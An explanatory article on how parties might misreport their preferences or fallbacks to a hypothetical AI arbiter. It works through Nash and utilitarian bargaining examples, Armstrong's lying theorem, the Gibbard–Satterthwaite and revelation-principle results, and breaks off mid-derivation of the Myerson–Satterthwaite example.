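# Misreporting Preferences to an AI Arbiter

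## The setting: principals, an arbiter and a computed settlement

An AI arbiter is a single AI system that settles a conflict among several parties by working out what they would agree to. A party misreports its preferences when it tells the arbiter something false about what it wants, or about what it would have without a deal, to get a better settlement. The topic draws on bargaining theory, which studies how people with conflicting aims divide what they can gain together, and on mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that work even when people keep their preferences private. Nobody has built such an arbiter yet, but AI researchers seriously propose it, and most of the benefits they hope for depend on the arbiter having accurate information about the parties.

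### The proposal

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe this setting most clearly, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They start from contractualism, the view that people who value different things should live by terms they would all accept under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would meet and negotiate. Levine and colleagues think this is generally infeasible, and "costly and slow" even with advanced AI, so they want AI systems to approximate the agreement instead. One way is virtual bargaining, in which the system models each party's interests, fills the gaps with reasonable guesses, and simulates the negotiation. Following a rule that earlier bargains produced takes fewer resources. In their example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have consented to a New Year's Eve party. A police officer who does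 not know about the consent will enforce the ban, while a system that does know could allow an exception.

Levine and colleagues also ran a small test using 240 cases they wrote of the sort an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, is out of reach. In half of the cases, the best outcome for everyone required breaking a common rule. Language models prompted to simulate a bargain got nearly all the cases right, whereas models prompted to apply rules did poorly on the rule-breaking half. The simulated bargains also used the most computation. Levine and colleagues supplied the correct answers themselves, and the affected parties were characters in short written cases who had no chance to misreport their preferences. The test therefore supports the claim that models can do this kind of reasoning once they have the facts about the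 parties, but it doesn't show how they would get those facts.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly suggests that, where real agreement is missing, the system should be aligned with norms that people would hypothetically agree on. The most ambitious version appears in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence. It recommends that a superintelligence extrapolate the volition of all living humans, which means working out what they would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. It gives the modest reason that this is an obvious point on which many disagreeing parties could converge, and it treats the whole topic as mostly a distraction for now.

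An AI arbiter is attractive partly because it is fast and partly because it avoids the breakdowns that occur in human negotiations. One side may hold out too long for a better price until the other walks away, and both lose a deal that would have helped them. If the parties have bound themselves to accept an arbiter's settlement, they don't need to haggle, and the arbiter will find a deal whenever its model of their preferences indicates that one exists. It can also search through packages that people would never reach by bargaining over one item at a time.

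Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, agrees that good deals go unmade because finding the affected people, negotiating with them and enforcing the result cost too much. But instead of a single arbiter, he pictures a large population of personal AI agents that bargain for their owners, and he warns against imagining one "omniscient brain-God". To stop single homeowners from blocking a building project to demand an excessive payment, he has the neighbours join a club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the entries into one offer to the developer. That software is still a small arbiter, and its only information is what the neighbours entered.

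### The parts

The arbiter's principals are the people, groups or AI systems on whose behalf it settles. Each has a utility function, a set of numbers that represents how much that principal wants each outcome. The numbers must reflect choices between gambles, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough. If a principal finds a sure outcome exactly as good as a coin toss between two prizes, the number for the sure outcome lies halfway between the numbers for the prizes. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) uses numbers of this kind, taken from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games. They have no natural zero or unit, so they still represent the same preferences if a constant is added to all of them or they are all multiplied by the same positive factor.

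Each principal also has a fallback, which is what they get if there is no settlement. Nash set the utility of the fallback to zero. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) represents it as a separate point, called the status quo. This is more useful here because a principal can mislead an arbiter about the fallback as easily as about anything else.

The settlement rule is the function that maps the arbiter's model of the principals to an outcome. The arbiter can build this model by asking the principals and relying on their reports, or by inferring their preferences from what they do, such as what they buy, which offers they refuse and how they spend their time. Levine and colleagues leave room for both, since they count the burden of getting information from people among a method's drawbacks and let the system fill gaps with guesses.

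Nash needed neither source because he assumed that each bargainer "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", which he called an idealisation. Without this assumption, each principal has private information, meaning facts about their own preferences or fallback that others do not know. A mathematical rule written for the idealised case then has to run on the arbiter's estimate of those preferences and fallbacks.

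### Two settlement rules

Write uᵢ(x) for the utility of principal i under outcome x, and dᵢ for the utility of that principal's fallback. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the gains over the fallbacks:

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)

It considers only outcomes that leave nobody below their fallback. The utilitarian sum instead picks the outcome that maximises

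u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

and has no place for fallbacks at all.

Nash derived the rule of maximizing the product of gains from conditions that a reasonable settlement between two bargainers should meet. The first is efficiency: no available outcome may be better for both. The second is symmetry: if the bargainers' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. The third is that removing options the settlement did not use leaves it unchanged. The derivation also assumes that the units of utility are arbitrary and that gambles between outcomes are allowed. Both utility functions can therefore be rescaled so that each bargainer gains exactly 1 at the outcome with the largest product. Every other available outcome must then have gains that add up to 2 or less, because otherwise some gamble between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The problem can be enlarged with extra options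 until it forms a symmetrical square with one side along the line where gains add up to 2. In this larger problem, symmetry and efficiency leave only (1, 1). By the third condition, the settlement stays there when the extra options are removed.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. The largest product of gains comes from a trade in which Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. Bill gives up the ball, although it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because it helps to compensate Jack for the pen, which Bill values at 10. Maximising the utilitarian sum would leave the ball with Bill, for a total gain of 18 instead of 17, but that result depends on the units. If all of Jack's numbers were tripled, his preferences would be unchanged and so would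 the Nash solution, but the sum would now be higher with the ball going to Jack. Anyone who uses the utilitarian sum therefore needs a separate way to put different people's utilities on one scale.

The rules also differ in how they treat a badly placed minority. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose among proposals for cutting the cost of a medical visit for three equally large groups. One proposal saved the groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars, and another saved each group 51 dollars. The lopsided proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), and the equal one has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201). When the two rules led to different choices, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the higher product. Such cases were rare when the savings could only be 1, 51 or 101 (162 in 19,657), but made up about 17 per cent when Moore and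 colleagues drew the numbers at random from 1 to 101. These results give some reason to think that people would find a Nash arbiter's settlements acceptable, but no reason to think they would report their preferences to it honestly. Participants judged proposals for other people, using figures that the researchers supplied, and Moore and colleagues explicitly set strategic manipulation aside.

### Ana and Ben

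A small example is enough for most of what follows. Ana and Ben share the water of a river. Ana's utility is the square root of her share, and Ben's is his share. Both have a fallback utility of zero because without a settlement neither gets any water.

The square root means Ana is cautious. A guaranteed quarter of the river has utility √(1/4) = 1/2 for her, the same as a coin toss for the whole river or nothing. She would therefore trade the toss for a guaranteed quarter, while Ben would want a guaranteed half.

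Suppose the arbiter knows all this and uses the Nash solution. Call Ana's share x. Neither of them gains if water goes unassigned, so Ben gets 1 − x. With zero fallbacks the gains are √x and 1 − x, and the arbiter has to maximise

√x × (1 − x)

At the best x, a tiny shift of water from Ben to Ana must raise her gain by the same proportion as it lowers his. Per unit of water, √x rises by a proportion of 1/(2x) and 1 − x falls by a proportion of 1/(1 − x). Setting these equal gives 1 − x = 2x, so x = 1/3. The honest outcome therefore gives Ana a third of the river and Ben two thirds.

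| Ana's share | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 1.250 |
| 1/3 | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.385 | 1.244 |
| 1/2 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 1.207 |

With these numbers, the utilitarian sum gives Ana only a quarter of the water. She gets less than half under both rules because of the shape of her utility function. The first litres matter a great deal to her and later ones matter less, so a smaller share already gives her most of the benefit. Whether or not that is unfair, she would get more water if the arbiter believed her utility function was like Ben's.

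### Misreports, staged behaviour and cultivated preferences

A misreport is a knowingly false statement to the arbiter about one's preferences or fallback, made to get a better settlement. Ana could misreport her preferences by saying that the last litre is worth as much to her as the first. She could misreport her fallback by claiming to have a well on her land, which would make the fallback look better than zero.

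Staged behaviour is conduct that a principal would not otherwise choose, but adopts because the arbiter will infer preferences from it. If the arbiter ignores what Ana says and reads her farm accounts, she can take gambles with her crops that she would normally refuse. She has told no lie and the accounts are accurate, but they make her seem more willing to take risks than she is.

A cultivated preference is one that the principal really holds but adopted because holding it would improve the settlement. Suppose Ana works on herself until she truly does not mind the gamble. Her report is now true and sincere, and the arbiter's picture of her is correct, but she has still deliberately changed the settlement.

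In all of these cases, unlike in ordinary conduct, the principal says, does or wants something that they would not if no arbiter were going to use it. Hardly anyone describes their utility function unprompted, so the test for statements is whether Ana would give the same answer to someone who could do nothing with it, or write it in a diary. If a crop's price goes up and she plants it even though it needs more water, that is ordinary conduct. The arbiter may learn something from the planting, but she would have planted it anyway. The test has no clear answer when a person partly wants the new crop and partly wants the water that comes with seeming to want it.

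The same question distinguishes honest mistakes from misreports. If Ana sincerely believes that she is bolder than she is, her report is false and may move the settlement as far as a lie would, but she would have written the same thing in her diary. An arbiter that knew her better could correct the mistake without resistance from her, since she was not trying to hide the truth. If she were misreporting, she would have a reason to make the correction fail.

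### What exists in 2026

Today's tools do parts of this job, and some of them help people negotiate. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) presents a language-model system for pre-mediation, the stage before the parties meet, when a mediator learns what each side wants. The system is meant to complement human mediators, and two studies compared it with a human mediator on preparing for a conflict between roommates. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports that AI mediators suggested trade-offs significantly more often than human ones, and that sellers scored better with an AI mediator when there was a lot of joint gain to find. The evidence for the sellers' result is weak (p = 0.04). Neither system is an arbiter, because parties in mediation can still refuse the proposed settlement.

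The existing system closest in name to an AI arbiter is the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of dispute resolution. It started with two-party, documents-only construction cases, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. All parties must opt in. The system then summarises the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and makes final, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The association's own early testing suggests savings of roughly 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. The law firm Dechert, in *Arbitration* (2026), notes that the association considers the tool "not suitable", at least for now, for disputes that turn on live witnesses or complex facts. The tool works out who is right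 from contracts and evidence, without asking how much each side wants each outcome or looking for the best deal between them.

Other systems are still only plans. In a research programme thesis for the British funding agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) envisages AI agents that faithfully represent people in negotiating and verifying agreements. Researchers have also published design sketches for contracts that would send disputes to automated adjudicators. No existing system takes many principals' preferences and computes a settlement that binds them.

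In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one side's submissions and returns a non-binding decision. The association offers it for developing legal or negotiation strategy, and Dechert advises parties to use it to test the documents they plan to file. A principal with similar access to an arbiter's settlement rule could test different accounts of their preferences before choosing one to submit.

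## Why misreporting pays under the usual settlement rules

Ana can find a misreport that benefits her without using a simulator. If she tells the arbiter that her utility equals her share of the water, x, just as Ben's equals his, the arbiter will maximise x × (1 − x) instead of √x × (1 − x). The new product is largest at x = 1/2, so she gets half the water instead of a third. Her true utility rises from 0.577 to 0.707, while Ben's falls from 0.667 to 0.5.

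### A lie about risk

The same calculation works for a whole family of utility functions. Suppose Ana reports xᵃ and Ben reports (1 − x)ᵇ, with a and b somewhere between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1 means linear utility, and a smaller exponent means more caution about gambles. As before, the best division is where Ana's proportional gain from a little more water equals Ben's proportional loss:

a/x = b/(1 − x), so x = a/(a + b)

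When both report honestly, a = 1/2 and b = 1, so Ana gets a third. Whatever Ben reports, Ana's share rises with a, so she does best to report the largest exponent the arbiter will accept. The same is true for Ben. The table shows Ana's share for each pair of reports. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, works out the same shares for the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff.

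| | Ben reports linear utility | Ben reports a square root |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reports linear utility | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Ana reports a square root | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Ana gets more in the top row whichever column Ben chooses, and Ben gets more in the left column whichever row Ana chooses.

With only one good to divide, nobody can credibly lie about how they rank the outcomes, because everyone knows that each person, like Ana with water, prefers more to less. The square root and the linear function rank all the shares in the same order and differ only on gambles, where the report makes Ana look as willing to take risks as Ben. An arbiter that had watched her choose between fixed amounts of water all her life would have seen nothing to contradict the report.

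Ana also gains by misreporting under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, another standard one, which gives each principal the same fraction of the most they could gain. She gets 38 per cent of the river if she is honest, and again gets half if she claims linear utility. Kıbrıs connects such cases to a 1981 proof by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that, under both rules, a bargainer gains when a more cautious person with the same ranking of outcomes replaces the opponent.

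### The least concave claim

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved the general result for the Nash solution. Their bargainers may report any concave utility function, where each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. A person with such a function never prefers a gamble to getting its average amount for certain. Reporting the least concave function is then a dominant strategy, which means it does at least as well as any other report, whatever the opponent reports. For a single good, the least concave function is linear, and when both bargainers report it, they divide the good equally.

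If a concave function starts at zero, the latest unit adds no more than the average unit so far, so at share x the function can rise by a proportion of at most 1/x per unit. A linear function reaches that limit at every share. The arbiter keeps moving water to Ana until her proportional gain from more water falls to Ben's proportional loss, so she gets the most water by claiming a linear function.

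Ben's utility is already linear, so his best report is the truth and only Ana lies. The result favours her because she is cautious and gains by hiding it. Gómez (2003) observes the same of a case with the same shares in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*. No water is wasted, and some people will think an equal split fairer than the honest result, but the arbiter could have split the river equally without asking either of them for a report.

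Gómez also considers what happens if people can claim to love risk. If both sides' claims are greedy enough, the Nash solution no longer gives a division, and in his model a coin toss decides who gets everything. The dominant strategy then disappears. With Ana's and Ben's true preferences, equilibria (sets of reports that nobody can improve on by changing only their own) can give Ana any share from a quarter to a half. She won't accept less than a quarter, because a quarter is worth as much to her as the coin toss, and Ben won't accept less than a half for the same reason.

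It then matters who commits first. When the fallback is worthless, the Nash solution gives each principal at least half of the highest utility they reported. If Ben commits to reporting that three quarters of the river is only half as good as all of it, Ana has to choose between a quarter of the river and the coin toss. Gómez considers the restriction to concave claims acceptable when an arbitrator runs the procedure, but unreasonable when people bargain by themselves. An AI arbiter could impose the restriction by rejecting any report that someone loves risk. In this example, that would help Ana, who is the one who would lie.

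### Several goods

When there are several things to divide, people can also lie about what they would trade for what. In Nash's example of Bill and Jack, Bill gave up a ball to help compensate Jack for a pen that Bill valued at 10. Suppose Bill tells an arbiter that the pen is worth only 3 to him. His gain from the original trade now seems to be 5, and Jack's is also 5, so the product is 25. If Bill keeps the ball, the apparent gains are 7 and 4, and the product is 28. Because 28 is higher, the arbiter lets him keep the ball. Bill's true gain rises from 12 to 14, and Jack's falls from 5 to 4.

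This is an old haggling tactic, and it works under other rules too. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) studies the egalitarian rule, which makes the smallest gain as large as possible. It finds that a principal profits under this rule by understating the value of what they receive and overstating the value of what they give away. In one example, a principal who reports 2.5 instead of 3 for an item ends up with all of it.

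The best size for such a lie depends on what the others report, so with several goods there is no dominant strategy. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied which sets of lies are stable when two people divide any number of goods. They report concave utility functions, and the division rule belongs to a class that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. He showed that any division the two could reach with their true preferences, by trading in a competitive market from equal shares, is also an equilibrium outcome when they can lie.

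To see why a market should appear here, suppose Ana and Ben share a pasture as well as the river. Ana would spend two thirds of any budget on water and one third on pasture, and Ben would do the reverse. If each started with half the river and half the pasture, and they could trade equal shares of one for the other, Ana would end up with two thirds of the river and one third of the pasture, and Ben with the rest.

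Now suppose that both instead tell a Nash arbiter that water and pasture are worth the same to them, unit for unit, however much they have. By his own report, Ben would get 2 from owning everything, so the arbiter must give him at least 1. Ana can therefore get only bundles whose water and pasture add up to at most 1, which are the bundles she could have bought in the market. The best of them for her is two thirds of the river and one third of the pasture. Her report limits Ben in the same way. On these reports, every division that gives each of them a total of 1 has the same product. Sobel's game lets the players break the tie, so they can settle on the market division, and neither can then gain by changing their report.

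Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends the result to any number of people, who may start with different possessions, and to every rule that is efficient on the reported utilities and leaves nobody worse off than their fallback. He also proves a converse. If everyone would rather have some of each good than go without one, any equilibrium in which all the claims are linear gives a market outcome. If an arbiter accepted only linear claims and the principals found an equilibrium, the result would therefore be efficient by their true preferences, even though nearly all the reports would be false.

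This is reassuring only if the principals find such an equilibrium, and the rate of exchange that both must claim depends on their true preferences, which are private. Gómez notes that Sobel also gives an ordinary example of an equilibrium with non-linear claims, so the principals may not end up in a market at all. The harm is limited in one kind of market, the Fisher market, where buyers with fixed budgets face prices at which everything sells. With honest reports, the result maximises the Nash product, weighted by budget if the budgets differ. *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) proves that when the buyers have linear utilities and all of them may lie, the equilibrium still achieves at least half of the best possible Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the true utilities.

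Shared projects are the worse case. Suppose Ana and Ben could build a dam. Each unit costs 1 and is worth 0.7 to each of them, or 1.4 in total, so they should build it. But if Ben claims that a unit is worth only 0.1 to him, no settlement will charge him more than that, because by his own report he would end up below his fallback. Ana would then have to pay 0.9 for something worth 0.7 to her, so she can do no better than a report that stops the dam. If she also claims 0.1, Ben is in the same position, and neither can gain by changing only their own report. Kıbrıs constructs an equilibrium of this kind, in which nothing gets built although everyone would gain from building. Many of the conflicts that people want an AI arbiter to settle, such as those over noise rules, involve shared outcomes and are more like the dam than the pasture.

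### The utilitarian sum

If a utilitarian arbiter simply added up the utilities people reported, Ana could win disputes by multiplying all of hers by a thousand. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gives axioms for a rule that scales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Under this rule, multiplying her utilities has no effect, but Ana can still misreport how much she values the options between her best and her worst.

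Suppose Ana and Ben must choose among four plans for the valley. Plan A is Ana's favourite, B is Ben's, C is a compromise, and D is worthless to both.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's true utility | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ben's true utility | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sum of honest reports | 1.2 | 1 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Sum if Ana reports 0.5 for C | 1.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

With honest reports, the arbiter picks the compromise, C. If Ana says that C is worth only 0.5 to her, the arbiter picks A, which now has the highest reported total. Ana's true value rises from 0.7 to 1, Ben's falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the true total falls from 1.3 to 1.2. Ana has still ranked the plans honestly and has only understated how much she likes the compromise.

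Ben can defend himself by lying too. If he reports 0 for A, its sum drops to 1, and the compromise wins again with 1.1. But if both claim to want only their favourite, C scores 0 and A and B tie at 1. A coin toss between A and B gives Ana 0.5 on average, which is worse for her than the compromise, and Ben 0.6, which is no better for him.

The river example shows how much Ana can gain by misreporting under the scaled sum. If she is honest, she gets a quarter of the water. Suppose she instead claims that her utility rises at a steady rate until she has 99 per cent of the water and not at all after that. This claim is concave, and up to that point each unit of water adds slightly more to her scaled utility than it takes from Ben's, so the arbiter gives her 99 per cent. A Nash arbiter would give her only half for the same claim.

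Under the sum, then, even Ben has to lie to protect himself. He can claim that his benefit rises at a constant rate until he has half the river, and that he wants no more. Taking a unit from that half would lower his number by 2, while under any concave claim Ana makes, a unit beyond her own half is worth less than 2 to her, so they split the river equally. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* proves more generally that, for any number of people and goods, market outcomes from equal shares are again equilibria of the lying game. It also gives conditions under which there are no other equilibria, apart from those in which people choose their reports at random.

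### Armstrong's theorem

All these lies work in much the same way, and Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, turned the pattern into a theorem about every settlement rule that depends only on fallbacks and reported utilities. In *Lying in negotiations*, he imagines that player X reports honestly and player Y knows X's utility function. An outcome is admissible if the rule would produce it for some utility function Y could have. According to the theorem, Y can get whichever admissible outcome Y likes best.

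The proof is short. Y picks an outcome, finds a utility function that would lead the rule to it, and claims to have that function. The rule treats Y the same as someone who really has it. Fixing the fallback so that Y can't misstate it changes little, because Y can still choose among the outcomes that are admissible given that fallback. Dropping the efficiency requirement doesn't help either, because the proof doesn't use it.

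In effect, X's honest report gives Y a menu of settlements to choose from. How alarming this is depends on how wide the menu is, which depends on which reports the arbiter accepts. If it accepts any report, Ana can say that 99 per cent of the river would suit her and that any other share would be far worse for her than no water at all. The Nash solution leaves nobody below their fallback, so the arbiter has to give her the 99 per cent. If it accepts only concave utility functions on which more water is never worse, Ana can get at most half the river when Ben reports honestly, as Crawford and Varian's result implies.

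The theorem also assumes that only one side knows the other's preferences. Armstrong says that if both utility functions are hidden, it is unclear how far anyone can exploit the rule. Another assumption is that only one side lies. When both lie, each side's lie determines which outcomes the other can reach. Kıbrıs likewise describes the equilibria of Sobel's game as ones where each person's bundle is the best they can reach given what the others claim. Lying can therefore also protect someone from the other side's lie. If Ben were as cautious as Ana and reported this truthfully, her linear claim would leave him a third of the river, but he could get back to a half by making a linear claim too.

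Finally, some menus give players no reason to lie. Armstrong's example is the random dictator, a rule that draws one player by lot and does whatever that player wants. Y can still choose freely among the admissible outcomes, but Y's report matters only if Y is drawn, and then Y does best to ask for what Y really wants. Honesty is therefore the best policy under this rule, even though the theorem holds for it. However, rules that remove the incentive to lie tend to leave the players worse off. A fair draw for the whole river is worth 0.5 each to Ana and Ben, while the honest Nash division would have given them 0.577 and 0.667.

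### What a liar has to know

Armstrong's liar needs to know the other side's whole utility function, but many lies require less knowledge. Ana can claim linear utility over the river without knowing anything about Ben. In the choice between the four plans, she needs to know something about him, because her lie works only if his numbers for A and C are close enough together. Suppose Ben's true numbers were 0 for A and 0.45 for C, the compromise. If Ana were honest, C would still win with a score of 1.15, and she would get 0.7. If she reported 0.5 for C, it would score 0.95, A and B would tie at 1, and the coin toss would give her 0.5 on average.

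Extra principals make it harder to tell when this kind of lie will work. If a thousand people rate the plans, Ana can change the result by lowering her rating of C by 0.2 only when C leads by less than 0.2. To judge whether it does, she would have to guess the total of the other 999 reports. Armstrong similarly argues that it is harder to construct one false utility function that exploits many different partners.

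But having many participants doesn't prevent a lie that works without being tailored to the others' preferences. If a hundred people share the river under the Nash solution, each gets a share equal to their own exponent divided by the sum of all the exponents. If the other 99 have linear utility, Ana gets 0.5/99.5, or about 0.5% of the water, when she is honest and 1% when she claims linear utility. Her share nearly doubles, whereas it grew by half when she shared only with Ben. Each of the others loses about 0.5% of their water, so none of them has much reason to investigate.

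Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, study which lies a person could find without knowing anyone else's report. They call a lie obvious if it improves the liar's best or worst possible result across all the reports others might make. For objects that people cannot split, they show that maximising the Nash product allows obvious lies with any number of people. The product is zero if anyone gets nothing they value, so the rule gives everyone something they value whenever possible. A person who might otherwise get their least favourite object can improve their worst case by claiming to value only their favourite. Maximising the scaled utilitarian sum allows obvious lies with two people, but Psomas and Verma found a version that does not when there are three or more. Whether adding principals removes obvious lies therefore depends on the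 rule.

Making the questions very simple does not help either. Nobody can exaggerate with yes-or-no answers, but *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) gives an example with several people in which one false answer under the Nash solution raises the liar's utility from 1/2 to 11/20.

A gain of a tenth is small, and some evidence suggests that small gains are typical. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) studies voters who divide a shared budget among projects. It proves that under the Nash product a single liar can at most double their utility, however many voters there are, even when voters may report any concave utility function. Ana's lie about the river, which raises her utility by 22 per cent, is well within that limit. Under the egalitarian rule, the possible gain grows with the number of projects. In the paper's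 experiments with simulated yes-or-no ballots, at least one voter could almost always gain by lying under the Nash rule, but the gain was never large.

They suggest that a low limit may be enough in practice, since learning the other voters' preferences and working out a useful lie may take more effort than the lie is worth. That is plausible for a person filling in a ballot about a city budget, but less so for a principal with a lot at stake who can try out reports on a copy of the arbiter. It does not apply to Ana, who can work out her lie without any effort.

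## What it costs to make honesty safe

Ana can gain by lying about the river because the Nash solution depends on what she reports about gambles. The arbiter could use another settlement rule. Economists have spent decades looking for strategyproof rules, under which no principal can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Such rules exist, but using one means losing much of what made an arbiter attractive.

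Suppose the rule for the river uses no chance and wastes no water. If two of Ana's possible reports led to different shares, she would always send the one that gave her more. Under a strategyproof rule, her share therefore cannot depend on her report, and Ben's cannot depend on his. But Ana gets whatever Ben does not, so her share cannot depend on his report either, and the arbiter has to fix the division before anybody reports.

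| Rule | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Can lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution with honest reports | 0.577 | 0.667 | yes |
| Fixed equal split | 0.707 | 0.5 | no |
| Coin toss for the whole river | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |

The coin toss is Armstrong's random dictator, which leaves both Ana and Ben worse off than the honest Nash division. The equal split wastes nothing here, and Ana prefers it, but it is safe from lies only because it doesn't depend on what anyone wants. That is a drawback when there is something to trade. In the pasture example, if the arbiter halves both the river and the pasture, Ana and Ben miss a trade that is worth as much to each of them as 6 per cent more of everything.

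### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a general limit on strategyproof rules. Suppose a rule picks one outcome without using chance, at least three outcomes are possible, and the principals may have any preferences over them. If the rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning one particular principal always gets their favourite outcome whatever the others report.

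Satterthwaite's version is about rankings, but Gibbard's covers reports of any form, including utilities. Reporting utilities doesn't help because a strategyproof rule without chance cannot use them. Imagine two people who rank the plans for the valley in the same order but differ in how strongly they feel. If the rule gave them different plans in the same situation, both would agree on which plan was better, so the person with the worse one would copy the other's report.

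The proof can use the same idea of a menu as Armstrong's theorem. Take three of the valley plans: A, B and the compromise C. Ana's report leaves Ben a menu of plans, and if honesty is always best for him, he must get his favourite plan from it. When Ana is honest, the menu must also include her own favourite. Some pair of reports leads to that plan. If Ben makes his report from that pair, Ana can get the plan by making hers, so if honesty is always best for her, her honest report must get it too. A further step shows that the menu depends only on which plan Ana puts first.

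Now suppose that when Ana puts A first, Ben's menu contains A and B but not C. Since any preferences are possible, Ana may like C second best, and Ben may like C best and B second best. Ben then gets B, which is Ana's least favourite of the three. If she claimed that C was her favourite, C would be on the menu, Ben would take it, and she would be better off. So a rule with such a menu is not strategyproof. The menu must contain either Ana's favourite alone or all the plans, and a similar argument shows that the same option must hold whichever plan is her favourite. Either Ana is the dictator, because Ben can only take her favourite, or Ben is, because he can take any plan he likes.

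The theorem depends on each of its assumptions. With only two possible outcomes, a majority vote is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the outcome the voter likes less. The theorem can also fail if some preferences are impossible. Suppose three neighbours want noise to end at 9 p.m., 10 p.m. and midnight, and each likes an hour less the further it is from their own. If the arbiter took the average, the third neighbour could make the result later by claiming to want 3 a.m. If it takes the median, 10 p.m., that claim changes nothing, and claiming an hour before 10 would move the result further from midnight.

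This escape works only in a narrow range of cases. Suppose the town must also choose a volume limit, and how late people will accept music depends even slightly on how loud it is. Border and Jordan proved that, for a standard class of such preferences, any strategyproof rule that follows unanimous wishes must again be a dictatorship. If an arbiter searches through whole packages of issues, as its supporters hope, it will usually encounter preferences of this kind.

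### Adding chance

Gibbard extended the analysis in 1978 to rules that use chance. He proved that a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over rules, each of which either counts only one principal's report or allows only two outcomes. Such a lottery is safe because the arbiter can draw the rule before reading the reports, and whichever rule it draws, an honest report does at least as well as any other. In 1980 Aanund Hylland extended results of this kind to reports that can take infinitely many values, as utilities can.

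The harder half of the theorem is showing that no other rules make honesty safe. For rules that use only rankings, the main step is to consider Ana swapping two neighbouring plans in her list. If the swap changed the chance of some third plan, then for some utilities she would gain by lying about the order of the two. Her swap can therefore only move probability between the two plans she swapped. This leaves the arbiter very little freedom in responding to her, and the only rules it can still use are these lotteries.

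If a randomly drawn person chooses among the four plans for the valley, the result is the coin toss between A and B, worth 0.5 to Ana and 0.6 to Ben. The arbiter could instead draw two plans at random and let Ana and Ben vote between them, with a coin toss if they disagree. Plans A, B and C then each win a third of the time, which gives Ana 0.567 and Ben 0.6. This is a little better, but the arbiter chooses the compromise, C, only a third of the time, even though it has the highest total.

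### The revelation principle

All these rules ask people directly for their preferences. The revelation principle, a basic result in mechanism design, shows that a more elaborate procedure cannot avoid the problem, even with rounds of offers, private channels and chances to revise.

For any equilibrium the principals reach in any procedure, an arbiter can be built that produces the same outcome and makes honesty an equilibrium. In the original procedure, each principal has a strategy that specifies what to do for any preferences they might have. The arbiter asks each principal what they want, works out what their strategy would have them do, plays the strategies against one another in the old procedure and announces the result. A lie could help a principal only by making the arbiter play different moves for them. But the principal could have made those moves in the old procedure and gained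 there too, which would mean the old procedure was not in equilibrium.

The principle does not restore the honest Nash division. The new arbiter would ask Ana for her true utility function, replace it with the linear one she would have claimed, and give her half the river. Ana no longer has to lie, but Ben still gets only half, as he would if she had lied.

Economists mostly use the principle to prove that a result is impossible. If no procedure with honest reports can reach it, no procedure can reach it in equilibrium. The principle does not guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium. It also assumes that the principals trust the arbiter to use their reports only as it promised. If Ana suspects that the arbiter will break its promise and give her a third of the river once it knows how cautious she is, she still has a reason to lie.

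### Trades that an honest arbiter must refuse

An arbiter could aim for less than strategyproofness and require only that honesty be each principal's best policy on average, provided that the others are honest too. It could also let money change hands. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even both concessions together are not enough for the sale of a single item.

Suppose Ben owns a pump that Ana might buy. It is worth v to her and c to him, each of these is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the owner of each number knows it. Ideally, they would trade whenever v is larger than c. A gap of g in Ana's favour has density 1 − g, so the average gain from trade would be

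∫₀¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

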